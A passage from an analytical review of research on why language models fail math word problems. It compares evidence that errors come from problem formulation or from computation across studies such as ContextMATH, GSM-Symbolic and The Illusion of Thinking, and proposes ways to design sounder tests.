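GPT-5 solved 82% of the stories whose formulation the judge accepted and 60% of the 15 whose formulation it rejected. Cao and colleagues call a correct formulation a prerequisite for a correct answer. If so, most of the 15 rejections must be misleading.

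This could happen in several ways. The model formulated and solved each story in response to separate prompts, so it may have misread a story in one response and understood it in the other. It may also have left a condition out of its summary but used it when solving. The judge also makes mistakes. The researchers compared its decisions with their own on outputs from two Qwen models and agreed with over 90% of them. At an error rate just under 10%, about a dozen of the 120 decisions would be wrong, though in some of those the judge would have accepted a formulation it should have rejected.

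A model can also reach the right answer from a wrong formulation, for example if the condition it missed doesn't affect the count. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a guess would rarely be right, but a model might recognize a well-known problem behind the story and recall its answer.

The test looks weaker still for Qwen3-32B. On the 2024 AIME stories, the judge accepted 77.1% of the model's formulations overall and 77.2% of those for stories the model answered correctly. A formulation was therefore almost no more likely to pass when the model had solved the story. Formulation surely matters for solving these stories, so the test is most likely too noisy to show it.

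Cao and colleagues find that formulation accuracy falls as the original problems get harder. Qwen3-4B's accuracy was 84.8% on MATH-500, 64.6% on the 2024 AIME and 47.1% on the 2025 AIME, but only the AIME figures include stories with hidden conditions. On plain stories alone, its accuracy still falls, from 84.8% to 74.2% and then 51.7%. The trend is less clear for GPT-5, the strongest model, whose accuracy rises from 90.5% to 93.3% and then falls to 80.0%.

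Sufficiency is the share of stories with an accepted formulation that the model solved. Qwen3-32B averaged 64.9%, so it failed on about a third of the stories it had apparently formulated correctly. Since these models write out their work, arithmetic is unlikely to be the main cause. *The Missing Primitive* (2026) suggests that models often fail to find the key idea of a solution. Qwen3.6-27B, a newer model, identified that idea in 24.7% of cases from the problem alone and in 92.3% when it saw a correct solution. Across the models in that study, 83.6% of failures occurred on problems where the model had not found the idea. But a model like Qwen3.6-27B misses the idea on about three-quarters of all problems, so much of that share would be expected even if missing the idea did not cause failures.

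### Do formulation errors cause 80% of failures?

The 80% comes from another part of the study. The researchers had GPT-5 sort the mistakes of DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B on the AIME stories into errors of formulation, calculation, logic and other kinds, such as cut-off answers. They counted a mistake only if the same model had solved the original problem. Formulation errors made up roughly 80% of each model's mistakes.

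The restriction makes sense if the question is why a model that can solve a problem fails when the same problem becomes a story. But it also means that failures are very likely to be attributed to formulation, because the story keeps the original mathematics and mainly adds the need to formulate it. The count excludes problems that were too hard for the model in any form, where its reasoning had failed.

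The published scores put a limit on how much this matters. DeepSeek-R1 failed 6 of the 60 original problems. Each has two story versions, so the restriction could have removed at most 12 of its 41 failures on the stories. If 80% of the other 29 were formulation errors, they would make up 57% of all 41. The same calculation for the other models gives lower figures:

| Model | Failures on 120 stories | Most that the restriction could remove | Smallest share due to formulation |
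|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41 | 12 | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43 | 20 | 43% |
| Qwen3-32B (average) | 53 | 29 | 36% |

These figures are minimums, provided GPT-5 sorted the errors correctly. The assumptions behind them are that the model also failed the story version of every original problem it failed, and that none of those failures involved formulation errors. Some of the problems that the restriction removed probably had formulation errors too.

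The separate formulation test gives a similar result. Of GPT-5's 27 wrong answers, 10 (37%) had a rejected formulation and 17 had an accepted one. Qwen3-32B's scores imply that a little over a third of its wrong answers had a rejected formulation. A noisy test tends to understate this share because it mixes up good and bad formulations. The true figures may therefore be higher, but they would have to be much higher to reach 80%.

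Comparing each story with its original gives a more direct estimate of how much accuracy the model loses in formulation, because the original in effect supplies a perfect formulation. Qwen3-32B averaged 56% on the AIME stories and 76% on the originals, so perfect formulation would add about 20 points. The gain from perfect reasoning is harder to estimate. It would be about 15 points if only the accepted formulations were usable, and about 28 if those behind the model's other correct answers were usable too. Since 20 falls between these two estimates, neither stage is clearly the bottleneck.

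In their conference slides, Cao and colleagues conclude that the primary weakness is "problem formulation, not calculation", but also that models face a "dual bottleneck". The second description fits their data better.

### Errors in the model or in the story

GPT-5's labels also depend on the stories being clear. The researchers do not report comparing these labels with human ones, and the case they print in full is a questionable example of a formulation error.

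The original problem has two rectangles, each with one side on the same line. In the story, they become platforms beside a straight track. The Alpha Pad is 107 meters long and 16 wide, and the Echo Deck is 184 meters long and 17 wide. The track passes through the Alpha Pad's back-right and front-right corners and the Echo Deck's front-left and front-right corners. The answer key is correct only if the first two corners are 107 meters apart and the other two are 184 meters apart, so "long" has to mean from back to front for the Alpha Pad but from side to side for the Echo Deck.

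DeepSeek-R1 measured length from back to front on both platforms. This reading is consistent and arguably more natural, but GPT-5 classed it as a misinterpretation.

R1 mistakenly put the platforms on the same side of the track, although the corner labels imply that they lie on opposite sides. Even with the expected dimensions, this would have given a distance of about 106.9 meters instead of 104. The printed part of GPT-5's diagnosis doesn't include this error.

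Cao and colleagues describe another of R1's failures, in a story about a gear. The time for one rotation is adjustable but "must not exceed six rotations per minute". R1 failed to deduce that a rotation takes at least 10 seconds. The deduction is simple, but the sentence states a limit on time as a speed.

Including the one about drones, three of the few stories that the paper shows have faulty wording. The stories shown may be unrepresentative, and the reviewers checked every item. Still, some of the counted failures were probably caused by mistakes made by the person or model that wrote the story.

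### A separate formulation step

If formulation is the weak stage, it might help to give it to a model of its own. Cao and colleagues tried this with Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. One model turned the story into an abstract problem, and a second model solved that problem without seeing the story. They also trained versions of the first model on pairs of stories and original problems. The table gives average accuracy over the five sets of stories:

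| Solver | Solves the story itself | Untrained 8B formulates | Untrained 14B formulates | Trained 8B formulates | Trained 14B formulates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 53.9% | 48.9% | 53.4% | 20.8% | 22.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57.7% | 51.8% | 56.2% | 21.8% | 24.6% |

A separate formulation step lowered accuracy in every case. In this arrangement the conjunctive assumption holds almost by design, because the solver can't recover anything that the first model left out. A model that works from the story can reread it when a calculation gives a strange result, so solving the problem may be part of how the model comes to understand it.

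The results also cast some doubt on the judge, o1-mini. It had accepted slightly more of the 8B model's formulations (73.8%) than of the 14B model's (72.4%), yet both solvers did more than 4 points better with the 14B model's formulations. The experiment used only one formulation per story, so chance may account for part of the difference. But if the difference is real, o1-mini accepted some formulations that were of little use to a solver.

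Training the formulation model cut accuracy by more than half. Cao and colleagues saw no sign of overfitting and concluded that formulation is hard to learn from pairs of stories and problems alone.

Another explanation is that the training removed the model's written steps. Each training pair consisted of a story and the finished abstract problem, without the working between them. A model trained on these pairs would have to deduce the drones' 729 and 2,187 before writing anything down, and the earlier experiments with Codex suggest that formulation suffers without written steps. The researchers didn't test this explanation, but they could by adding the deductions to the training pairs.

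### Training on whole solutions

Training on complete solutions worked much better. The researchers started with base models, which have had no training in following instructions or reasoning at length. They trained one version of each on 50,000 abstract problems with solutions, another on story versions of the same problems, and a third on both. All three versions had the same number of training steps. These are the results for Qwen3-14B on the 2024 AIME:

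| Training | Original | Plain story | Hidden conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.8% | 11.0% | 4.8% |
| Abstract problems | 50.4% | 39.0% | 25.2% |
| Stories | 58.3% | 46.4% | 38.8% |
| Both | 56.5% | 52.5% | 38.8% |

Training on stories raised the score on hidden conditions by nearly 14 points more than training on abstract problems did. But it also raised the score on the original problems by 8 points more, and those don't require formulating a problem from a story. The source of the solutions may explain some of this advantage. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the solutions to the abstract problems and Qwen3-32B wrote those to the stories, and a Qwen model may learn more easily from another Qwen model.

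Even so, training on stories seems to have helped with formulation in particular. After training on abstract problems, the model's score with hidden conditions was half its score on the originals, compared with two-thirds after training on stories.

### Harder problems and newer models

Cao and colleagues contrast their result with that of Cheng and colleagues, who found that formulation was not the main obstacle on grade-school problems. Cao and colleagues suggest that it becomes the main obstacle when a complex story surrounds the mathematics. That is plausible, but the studies also differ in whether the models could write out their working. Cheng and colleagues drew their conclusion from models that had to answer directly, while the models Cao and colleagues tested could write thousands of words of working.

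*STaD* (2026) supports the view that formulation matters more on harder problems. It supplied models with missing reasoning steps and defined a bottleneck as the smallest set of steps a model must be given to get the answer right. For small models on a set of hard competition problems, the most common bottleneck was translating word problems, which occurred about twice as often as the next two, multistep reasoning and combinatorics. This is stronger evidence than sorting errors after the fact, because supplying the step changed the result.

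It is less clear whether the same holds for practical mathematics, which Cao and colleagues give as their reason for studying stories. Each of their stories contains one finished problem for the solver to find, whereas an engineer or analyst usually has to decide what to model in the first place. *How Far Are We?* (2026) tested language models on contest tasks of that kind, in which teams build a mathematical model of an open-ended situation, and found that execution was the larger problem. The language models generally proposed sensible approaches but then left derivations incomplete or wrote code that didn't run. A language model also grouped the causes of failure in that study, so those categories need the same caution as GPT-5's.

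GPT-5 appears to be the newest model with published scores on ContextMATH. The models of late 2026 are far better at mathematics. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* gives results from the research group Epoch AI on the hardest part of FrontierMath, a test of very advanced mathematics. Claude Opus 4.5 had scored below 10% in early 2026, but GPT-5.5 reached about 75% and Claude Fable 5 88%.

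Models this strong should solve nearly all the original AIME problems, which would make the benchmark easier to interpret. The restriction in the error count would then exclude almost nothing, and any large drop on the stories would have to come from formulation or from the stories themselves. Someone should correct the drones' threshold and the dimensions of the Echo Deck before running that test.

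## When a lower score is read as a failure of reasoning

Cao and colleagues tested formulation separately before blaming it for lower scores, whereas two widely discussed papers from Apple relied mainly on the scores. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) changed the numbers in grade-school problems or added an irrelevant clause. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) gave models puzzles that need longer and longer solutions. Scores fell in both studies, and both papers concluded that the models lacked genuine or general reasoning ability. Both let the models write out their steps, so neither paper is about direct answering.

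The scores don't support such broad conclusions. Some drops were no larger than chance would produce, and some came from trouble with arithmetic or with carrying out a long list of moves. Some test items had no solution or more than one reasonable reading. The best evidence of a formulation problem is that models in 2024 often used irrelevant details in their calculations.

### New numbers in old problems

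Mirzadeh and colleagues took 100 GSM8K test problems, turned them into templates, and filled each template with new names and numbers 50 times. They prompted 25 models with eight worked solutions before each problem. In harder versions they added two clauses that call for more work, or one clause that has no effect on the answer. These are the scores of four models:

| Model | Original problems | New names and numbers | Two more clauses | Irrelevant clause |
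|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0% | 82.1% | 44.8% | 22.4% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Changing the numbers in a word problem does not change the correct formula, so if a model does worse only because the numbers are different, its arithmetic is the first thing to suspect. Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesize instead that current models are "not capable of genuine logical reasoning" and imitate solution steps from their training data.

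They checked the equations in Gemma's written solutions to see whether arithmetic errors explained the lower scores. Gemma got 98.9% of the equations right on GSM8K and 98.3% on the new versions. In a solution with four equations, that difference would lower accuracy by about 2 points, but Gemma's accuracy fell by 8. On the problems with two more clauses, 97.1% of its equations were right, so arithmetic can't explain a score of 41.8%. But those problems are also harder to formulate. One of them adds a third price band and a conditional discount to a question about the cost of a phone call.

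### How much of the drop is chance?

Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, reanalyzed the published scores. They divide solving a word problem into translating the text into operations and performing those operations, and count only the first as reasoning. When they analyzed each model separately, only 3 of the 25 did significantly worse on the new versions, and one did significantly better. When they analyzed seven largely unrelated models as a group, they found weak evidence of a general decline (p = 0.047 using the largest model from each family and 0.078 using the smallest).

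Two of those four significant results rest on doubtful figures. Mirzadeh and colleagues list the same score on the new versions, 25.6%, for both the base and instruction-tuned Gemma 7B, although the two models scored 50% and 33% on the originals. They also list identical scores on the new versions for the base and instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B, the model that seemed to improve. At least one score in each pair is probably a copying error.

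Mirzadeh and colleagues also treated the variation in scores across their 50 sets of problems as a sign of fragile reasoning. But chance alone would give a model that solves 79% of problems a standard deviation of about 4 points on sets of 100, and the standard deviation of Gemma 2 9B's scores was 3.0 points.

In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not significant under these assumptions, but they reject the assumptions. They argue that a true reasoner who solves a problem should also solve it with different names, which Gemma 2 9B did not always do. Changing the names doesn't change the arithmetic, so this is fair evidence that the model was unreliable. It doesn't show that the model couldn't reason at all, unless reasoning has to be free of error.

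### How much of it is arithmetic?

The new numbers also tend to be larger. Ivanova and colleagues point to a template based on a problem with 62 toys, for which the new totals range from 100 to 500. They measured how often two models correctly add numbers of different lengths, and estimated the chance of getting all three operations in the template right. For Phi-3.5-mini, the estimate was 82.1% with the new range and 86.6% with a range close to the original. This 4.5-point difference is close to the 5.9 points the model lost overall.

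This is only one template, and the estimate of arithmetic errors is probably too high. It implies that Phi-3.5-mini would get at least one of three small sums wrong about 13% of the time, but the model failed only 12% of the original problems, counting errors of every kind.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) provide stronger evidence in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*. They retested 20 of the open models with written steps and accounted for differences in difficulty between templates. Accuracy changed significantly for 8 of the 20, including the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 7B but not the base version. They also confirmed that the new problems contain larger numbers. When they adjusted for this, the change was no longer significant for four of the eight models.

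This doesn't prove that larger numbers caused all of the drop in those four, because an effect can lose significance without disappearing. But when the eight models wrote Python functions for an interpreter to run, number size no longer had a significant effect on any of them.

The models also seem to have failed for different reasons. Phi-2's drop disappeared when Python did the arithmetic, which suggests calculation errors. Gemma 2B's drop disappeared when the sample solutions began by listing the given quantities and the goal, which suggests errors in matching each number to what it stood for. For Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B, Długosz and colleagues found no explanation except reliance on patterns from training. So in 2026 the claim that models generally score lower with new numbers looks weak, though some small models did.

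### Can larger numbers damage formulation?

If larger numbers only made the arithmetic harder, they would not affect scores when software did the arithmetic. The GSM-Ranges experiment in *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* tested this by replacing the numbers in 100 GSM8K problems at six levels of size. At level 1 the new numbers had as many digits as the originals, and at level 6 they ranged from 1 million to 10 million. The models wrote out their steps.

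The researchers had GPT-4o translate each wrong solution into Python without correcting its logic. They gave it the numbers from the problem but not the text, because it tended to repair faulty reasoning when the text was included. If the program gave the right answer, they classed the mistake as non-logical, which mostly means arithmetic. Otherwise they classed it as logical, which corresponds roughly to formulation. They checked 200 of these classifications by hand and agreed with 197.

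| Model | Logical errors, level 1 | Logical errors, level 6 | Non-logical errors, level 1 | Non-logical errors, level 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 24.3% | 38.5% | 3.6% | 37.2% |
| WizardMath 7B | 8.1% | 19.1% | 4.1% | 42.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 14.5% | 19.4% | 1.9% | 68.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 5.0% | 9.9% | 0.4% | 16.4% |
| GPT-4o | 5.1% | 5.3% | 0.1% | 5.2% |
| o3-mini | 5% | 4% | 0% | 0% |

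Larger numbers hurt arithmetic most, but they also made the smaller models choose wrong operations more often. GPT-4o did not have this problem, nor did o3-mini, which was trained to reason at length. Much of the increase in logical errors had appeared by level 3, where the numbers are still below 10,000. The researchers suggest that any number beyond the usual range of school problems is unfamiliar to these models, and that making it even larger has little further effect.

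As in GSM8K-Hard, some stories become absurd, such as one in which Judy teaches 3,124,213 dance classes every weekday. A model might set up the wrong calculation because the number is so implausible, which would be a formulation error caused by the test.

The smaller models could still formulate the problems with large numbers, but less reliably. When the researchers sampled 48 solutions per problem from four of these models, at least one solution had the right logic for 92% to 97% of problems at level 1 and 94% to 95% at level 6. One success in 48 is a lenient standard, but these results are hard to reconcile with the idea that larger numbers left the models unable to find the right formula.

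These results show that formulation and computation are not independent, because the size of the numbers affects both. This has only a modest effect on the product rule. On a test with equal numbers of level 1 and level 6 problems, Gemma 2 2B would formulate 75.7% of the level 1 problems and 61.5% of the level 6 problems correctly, and get the arithmetic right on about 95% and 40% of those, respectively. The averages are 68.6% for formulation and 67.4% for computation, which multiply to 46.2%, while its actual accuracy would be 48.2%.

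The results also make it more likely that small models' lower scores on GSM8K-Hard came partly from formulation.

The GSM-Ranges study also reports that models do better at arithmetic outside a word problem than within one. The researchers took the calculations models got wrong in their solutions and gave the models each one separately. This comparison is biased because it leaves out the calculations the models got right. A model that made mistakes at random would also get some of these calculations right on a second attempt.

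### The irrelevant clause

The largest drops in *GSM-Symbolic* came from adding one irrelevant clause to a problem. These drops are much too large to be due to chance, and Ivanova and colleagues found that every model did significantly worse. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, but o1-mini and Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

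When a problem included an irrelevant clause, the models did the arithmetic correctly but formulated the problem incorrectly. Mirzadeh and colleagues take such errors as evidence that models match patterns instead of understanding the mathematics. But in one of their own experiments, several models did about as badly even when the prompt included eight solved versions of the same problem without the clause. This complicates their interpretation because, as Ivanova and colleagues point out, a model that simply copied the pattern in those examples would have answered correctly.

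Some of the irrelevant clauses may also have been ambiguous. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) describes a new test in which GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote out their steps. Apple had not released its problems with irrelevant clauses, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new ones for 945 problems. Accuracy fell by almost the same amount as in the original study.

GPT-5.5 then judged whether each clause was irrelevant and kept only 117. It kept one about a discount on purchases of 50 or more anchors, for example, because the customer is buying fewer, but rejected one saying that a review reclassified three of a player's baskets as worth 2 points instead of 3. On the 117 remaining problems, accuracy fell by 0 to 2 points, a difference that could be due to chance. A sample this small could miss a drop of a few points, but not one as large as the 32 points GPT-4o lost in 2024.

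The filtering may have gone too far, because GPT-5.5 could have rejected the clauses that mislead language models, including some that a careful person would ignore. A second check by Claude Opus disagreed with GPT-5.5 on many clauses and kept 36% of them, though the drop in score was again small enough to be due to chance. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* defends subtracting unusually small fruit on the grounds that nobody would otherwise mention their size. That seems too generous, since the small kiwis still count toward Oliver's total of 190.

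The original clauses therefore probably caused both real formulation errors and reasonable misreadings. In Qu and Gomes's experiment, a misleading clause lowered Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy much more than a neutral one, which also suggests that some of the formulation errors were real. As of 2026, there is no good evidence that leading models still lose much accuracy when the added clause is clearly irrelevant. People with no stake in how the models perform should check the clauses before anyone uses them to settle the question.

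### Puzzles that need hundreds of moves

Shojaee and colleagues tested models that reason at length, including DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and let most of them write up to 64,000 tokens. One of their four puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. Solving it with n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 5 disks need 31 moves and 8 need 255. The models did well with few disks, but their accuracy fell to almost zero at around 8 or 9. Near that point they began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left.

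Shojaee and colleagues then put the solution algorithm in the prompt, so that the models only had to follow it, but accuracy hardly improved. They count this as a further limit on reasoning, but it also helps show where the models fail. A correct plan doesn't help a model whose main difficulty is carrying it out. Similarly, a written program barely improved direct answers in Sprague and colleagues' experiment.

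In a reply written largely by Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, made three objections:

- In another puzzle, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat. With six or more pairs and a boat for three, it has no solution, yet Shojaee and colleagues had counted the models' answers as failures.
- Long solutions may not fit in the output. At about 10 tokens per move, 64,000 tokens are enough for 12 or 13 disks, and some models stopped early to avoid writing too much.
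- Several models could write a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks.

The first objection is correct, and Shojaee and colleagues dropped those cases. They add that most models already failed with three pairs, which need only 11 moves.

The second objection doesn't explain the main result. Lawsen corrected an earlier, much higher estimate of the tokens needed and acknowledged that accuracy collapses well before the limit. Shojaee and colleagues also found that with 8 disks, the first wrong move typically came at around move 40, long before the model could run out of tokens. In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025), models attempted the same puzzle with a limit of 30,000 tokens and never reached that limit.

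The programs are better evidence, although Lawsen ran only a few trials. They suggest that the models knew the method but couldn't carry it out by hand. But the Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise, so a model could recall the program without working anything out.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tried to remove the problem of length by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, each time starting from the position it had reached. The model still began to fail at around 8 disks, which they attribute partly to limits in its reasoning. But the change also made the task harder in one way, because the model had to work out the next move from a half-finished position, whereas the original task let it follow the standard sequence from the start.

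The river puzzle tests included only cases that have a solution. Gemini reliably solved one with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which takes up to 200 moves, but struggled with five pairs and a boat for three. Solution length alone therefore doesn't determine difficulty. Large versions are easy if the boat is big enough, while small, tightly constrained ones require searching for a plan.

A constant rate of slips doesn't fully explain the Tower of Hanoi results either. If half of all attempts with 8 disks had gone wrong by move 40, Claude 3.7 Sonnet would be getting about 98.3% of moves right. At that rate, it would complete all 255 moves only about 1% of the time, which fits the collapse, but it would also complete the 31 moves for 5 disks only 58% of the time. It was nearly perfect with 5 disks, so its error rate per move must have been higher in the larger puzzle.

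The format of the answer may be one reason. Each entry in the list records which disk moves and between which pegs, but not where the other disks are. Lawsen notes that with many disks, models tend to go straight to the final list without writing out the positions in between. They have to keep track of those positions internally, so even this long answer may depend on computation that the model never writes down.

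### Execution with the plan supplied

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) argues that models fail on long, simple tasks because they make mistakes in execution. The paper tests this with a task that requires no planning. The prompt lists five-letter words, each with a whole number from −99 to 99. At every turn, the model receives a word, looks up its number, and adds it to a running total.

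In the first experiment, the models gave each new total without any reasoning. They could still read the earlier totals in the conversation, so this was not direct answering in the strict sense. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, the number of steps after which it still has a success rate s is

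H = ln(s) / ln(p)

A model with 99% accuracy per step has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 69 steps, and one with 99.9% accuracy has the same chance at about 693 steps. A small improvement in accuracy per step can therefore greatly increase the length of task a model can complete. Qwen3-32B fell short of even 69 steps because its accuracy declined as the task went on.

To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the earlier totals in the conversation with a chosen mix of right and wrong ones. Accuracy at turn 100 was somewhat lower than at the start even when all the earlier totals were right, so the length of the text caused some of the drop. Accuracy fell further as they added more wrong totals. They call this effect self-conditioning, in which a model becomes more likely to make mistakes when its own earlier mistakes are in the context. Larger models were no less prone to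 it, but models that reasoned before answering were unaffected.

They also gave models many words in a single turn. Without written steps, DeepSeek-V3 failed with as few as four words. DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning version of the same model, managed over 100 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, and GPT-5 more than 2,100. DeepSeek-V3's failure resembles the sharp fall after three calculations that Kurtulush found in direct answers to word problems.

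The experiment shows that execution errors alone can cause accuracy to collapse on a long task, even when the model has the full plan, but they may not have caused every failure in the Apple study. R1's limit of just over 100 steps is close to the 127 moves needed to solve a 7-disk Tower of Hanoi, but a move in that puzzle is not the same as an addition, and the tightly constrained river puzzles probably test planning.

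By 2026, Shojaee and colleagues had removed the unsolvable river puzzles, and Lawsen had accepted that models fail before they reach the output limit. The two sides still disagree about whether failing to carry out a known procedure counts as a failure of reasoning, which is partly a question of definition. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) argues that what a model can learn on such puzzles depends not only on the number of moves but also on how many actions are available at each step and how local their effects are.

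### Right answers without right reasoning

The opposite mistake is to treat a correct answer as proof of correct reasoning. A model that saw a test problem in training may remember the answer without formulating the problem or doing the arithmetic.

One way to detect memorization is to compare models' scores on old problems with their scores on new ones of the same difficulty. Zhang, Da and colleagues did this in 2024 with GSM1k, a set of problems written to resemble GSM8K, which they initially kept private to keep it out of training data. Some families of models did noticeably worse on the new problems, while the leading models did about equally well on both sets. Memorization therefore raised some scores, but it couldn't account for most of the best models' scores.

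Results on GSM-Ranges are similar. When the researchers replaced numbers with others of the same length, Gemma 2 2B's rate of logical errors rose from 18% to 24%, but Qwen2.5 7B's and GPT-4o's rose by only about a point. Llama 3.2 3B's and Phi-3 Mini's fell by about 2 points. With only 100 original problems, differences of a few points could easily be due to chance. The model o3-mini wrote 14% more tokens on the altered problems, which may mean that it partly remembered the originals.

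Shojaee and colleagues noticed another possible sign of memorization in competition problems. People did better on the 2025 AIME than on the 2024 one, but models did worse. The older problems had been public for longer, so models may have seen more of them in training.

Changing the numbers in a word problem can reveal that a model memorized the answer, but it can't detect memorized steps. A model that has memorized the steps for the problem about Natalia's clips can apply them to any number of clips and friends, so it would pass every version made from that template without formulating the problem from the story. Testing whether it can do so requires a problem with a different structure.

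Shortcuts and luck can also produce right answers. Subtracting 50 from 60 happens to give Weng's pay, and GPT-5 solved some competition stories even though a judge had rejected its formulation. *ReasonAgain* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) tests for this by turning a problem into a program, generating new versions with different inputs, and checking whether the model answers them consistently. The subtraction shortcut would give the wrong answer if Weng worked for 40 minutes instead. Accuracy fell considerably on this stricter test, which the paper interprets as a sign that the models' reasoning is fragile.

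That conclusion has the same problem as *GSM-Symbolic*. If a model always finds the right formula but makes an arithmetic mistake on 5% of problems, it will get five versions of the same problem all right only 77% of the time. A consistency test exposes lucky answers, but it also counts arithmetic mistakes as failures of reasoning unless software does the calculation.

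## Why the studies name different bottlenecks, and how to design a sound test

Five of the studies described so far tested the stages separately and named the weaker one. Two attributed errors to computation, and three attributed them mainly to formulation. The fourth column of the table below describes the main comparison behind each conclusion.

| Study | Problems | Models | Could the model write intermediate results? | What the researchers did | Stage blamed |
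|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | GSM8K, SVAMP | Llama-3 and Qwen2.5, 1–32B | No | Scored both stages | Computation |
| Sprague and colleagues | GSM8K, GSM8K-Hard | Four, from Mistral 7B to Llama 70B and GPT-4o mini | A plan, but not its results | Removed computation by using Python | Computation |
| Chung and Toshniwal | GSM8K, GSM-Symbolic | One Llama 8B, trained to write equations | Yes | Scored the equations with a program | Formulation |
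| Calais and colleagues | GSM8K, ENEM | 35, mostly small | Usually | Supplied the equation | Formulation |
| Cao and colleagues | Competition problems as stories | 61, up to GPT-5 | Yes | Scored formulation and sorted errors | Formulation, then reasoning |

The studies named computation as the bottleneck when models could not write intermediate results, and formulation when they could. Two of the three studies that named formulation also used problems that are harder to formulate than GSM8K's.

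Sprague and colleagues tested the same four models on the same GSM8K problems with and without written working. When the models had to answer straight from their own plans, handing the arithmetic to Python raised average accuracy by 53 points, from 27.9% to 81.3%. When they could work through the plan in steps, they already averaged 77.6%, so Python added less than 4 points. A researcher who ran only one of these comparisons would conclude either that computation is the bottleneck or that it hardly matters, depending on which one they ran.

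The bottleneck also depends on the problems. Cheng and colleagues barred written steps on both of their problem sets, but small models often did better on SVAMP's arithmetic than on its formulas. Barring written steps therefore makes computation the bottleneck only if the arithmetic is long enough to require them. Calais and colleagues tested the same models on two sets of problems. Formulation was probably the bottleneck on the Brazilian exam questions, but not clearly so on GSM8K.

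Comparisons between studies are less reliable, because no two rows of the table differ in only one respect. The studies by Cheng and colleagues and by Chung and Toshniwal come closest, since both tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama on GSM8K. But Chung and Toshniwal also retrained theirs, which seems to have made it worse at formulation. Cao and colleagues' study differs from Cheng and colleagues' in the stories, the models, the mathematics and the use of written steps, so comparing the two can't show which difference explains their different results.

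### One imaginary model, five methods

The studies also used different evidence to identify a bottleneck, which alone could have produced different conclusions. The imaginary model from the beginning formulates 60 problems out of 100 and can do the computation for 30, so it solves 18 if the stages are independent. Each method in the table would produce a different description of this model.

| Method | Result | Stage it points to |
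|---|---|---|
| Score each stage separately (Cheng and colleagues) | 60 formulated, 30 computed | Computation |
| Let Python carry out the model's plans (Sprague and colleagues) | Accuracy rises from 18 to 60 | Computation |
| Count the errors that remain after a program redoes the arithmetic (Chung and Toshniwal) | 42 errors removed, 40 left | Neither clearly |
| Compare stories with their equations (Calais and colleagues) | 18 stories solved, 30 equations solved | Formulation |
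| Sort the errors on problems that the model solves in their original form (Cao and colleagues) | 12 errors, all in formulation | Formulation |

The last two methods can't show that computation is the bottleneck, even when it is. Under the product rule, accuracy on equations divided by accuracy on stories is C / (F × C) = 1/F. Computation cancels out, so the ratio measures only formulation. The restriction in the last row has a similar effect, because it leaves out every problem whose mathematics the model can't do.

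If the conjunctive assumption holds, comparing the two stage scores identifies the bottleneck, even if the stages are not independent. But both scores must be valid, and Cheng and colleagues' letter formulas make that doubtful.

### Blame depends on the order of repair

A separate question is how much of the total loss each stage causes. The imaginary model fails on 82 problems. Computation alone fails on 42 of them, formulation alone on 12, and both on 28.

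| Order of repair | Gain from computation | Gain from formulation |
|---|---|---|
| Computation first | 42 (from 18 to 60) | 40 (from 60 to 100) |
| Formulation first | 70 (from 30 to 100) | 12 (from 18 to 30) |

The 28 problems on which both stages fail stay unsolved until both are repaired, so they count toward whichever stage is repaired second. Computation therefore accounts for 42 of the 82 lost points if it is repaired first and 70 if it is repaired second, which leaves 40 or 12 for formulation. Both answers are correct, so a statement such as "formulation causes half of the failures" has no definite meaning unless it specifies the order of repair.

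Most of the Newman studies sorted schoolchildren's errors by the first mistake, which amounts to choosing which step to count first. Here, this method would assign 40 of the 82 failures to formulation, although repairing formulation alone would fix only 12.

One way to avoid choosing is to average the two orders, which gives 56 points to computation and 26 to formulation. This average, which game theorists call the Shapley value, doesn't predict the result of any actual repair. Someone deciding whether to give a model a calculator needs to know that the calculator would add 42 points. It is more informative to report all four accuracies: with neither stage repaired, with each repaired alone, and with both repaired.

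The *PAL* experiments with Codex come close to providing this. Python added 28 points with a one-line formula and 49 with a step-by-step program.

Sprague and colleagues could measure the gains in only one order, first from the written plan and then from Python, because Python can't run a plan that the model hasn't written. Any problems that needed both a written plan and reliable arithmetic therefore count toward the 53 points that Python added.

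### Slips and guesses

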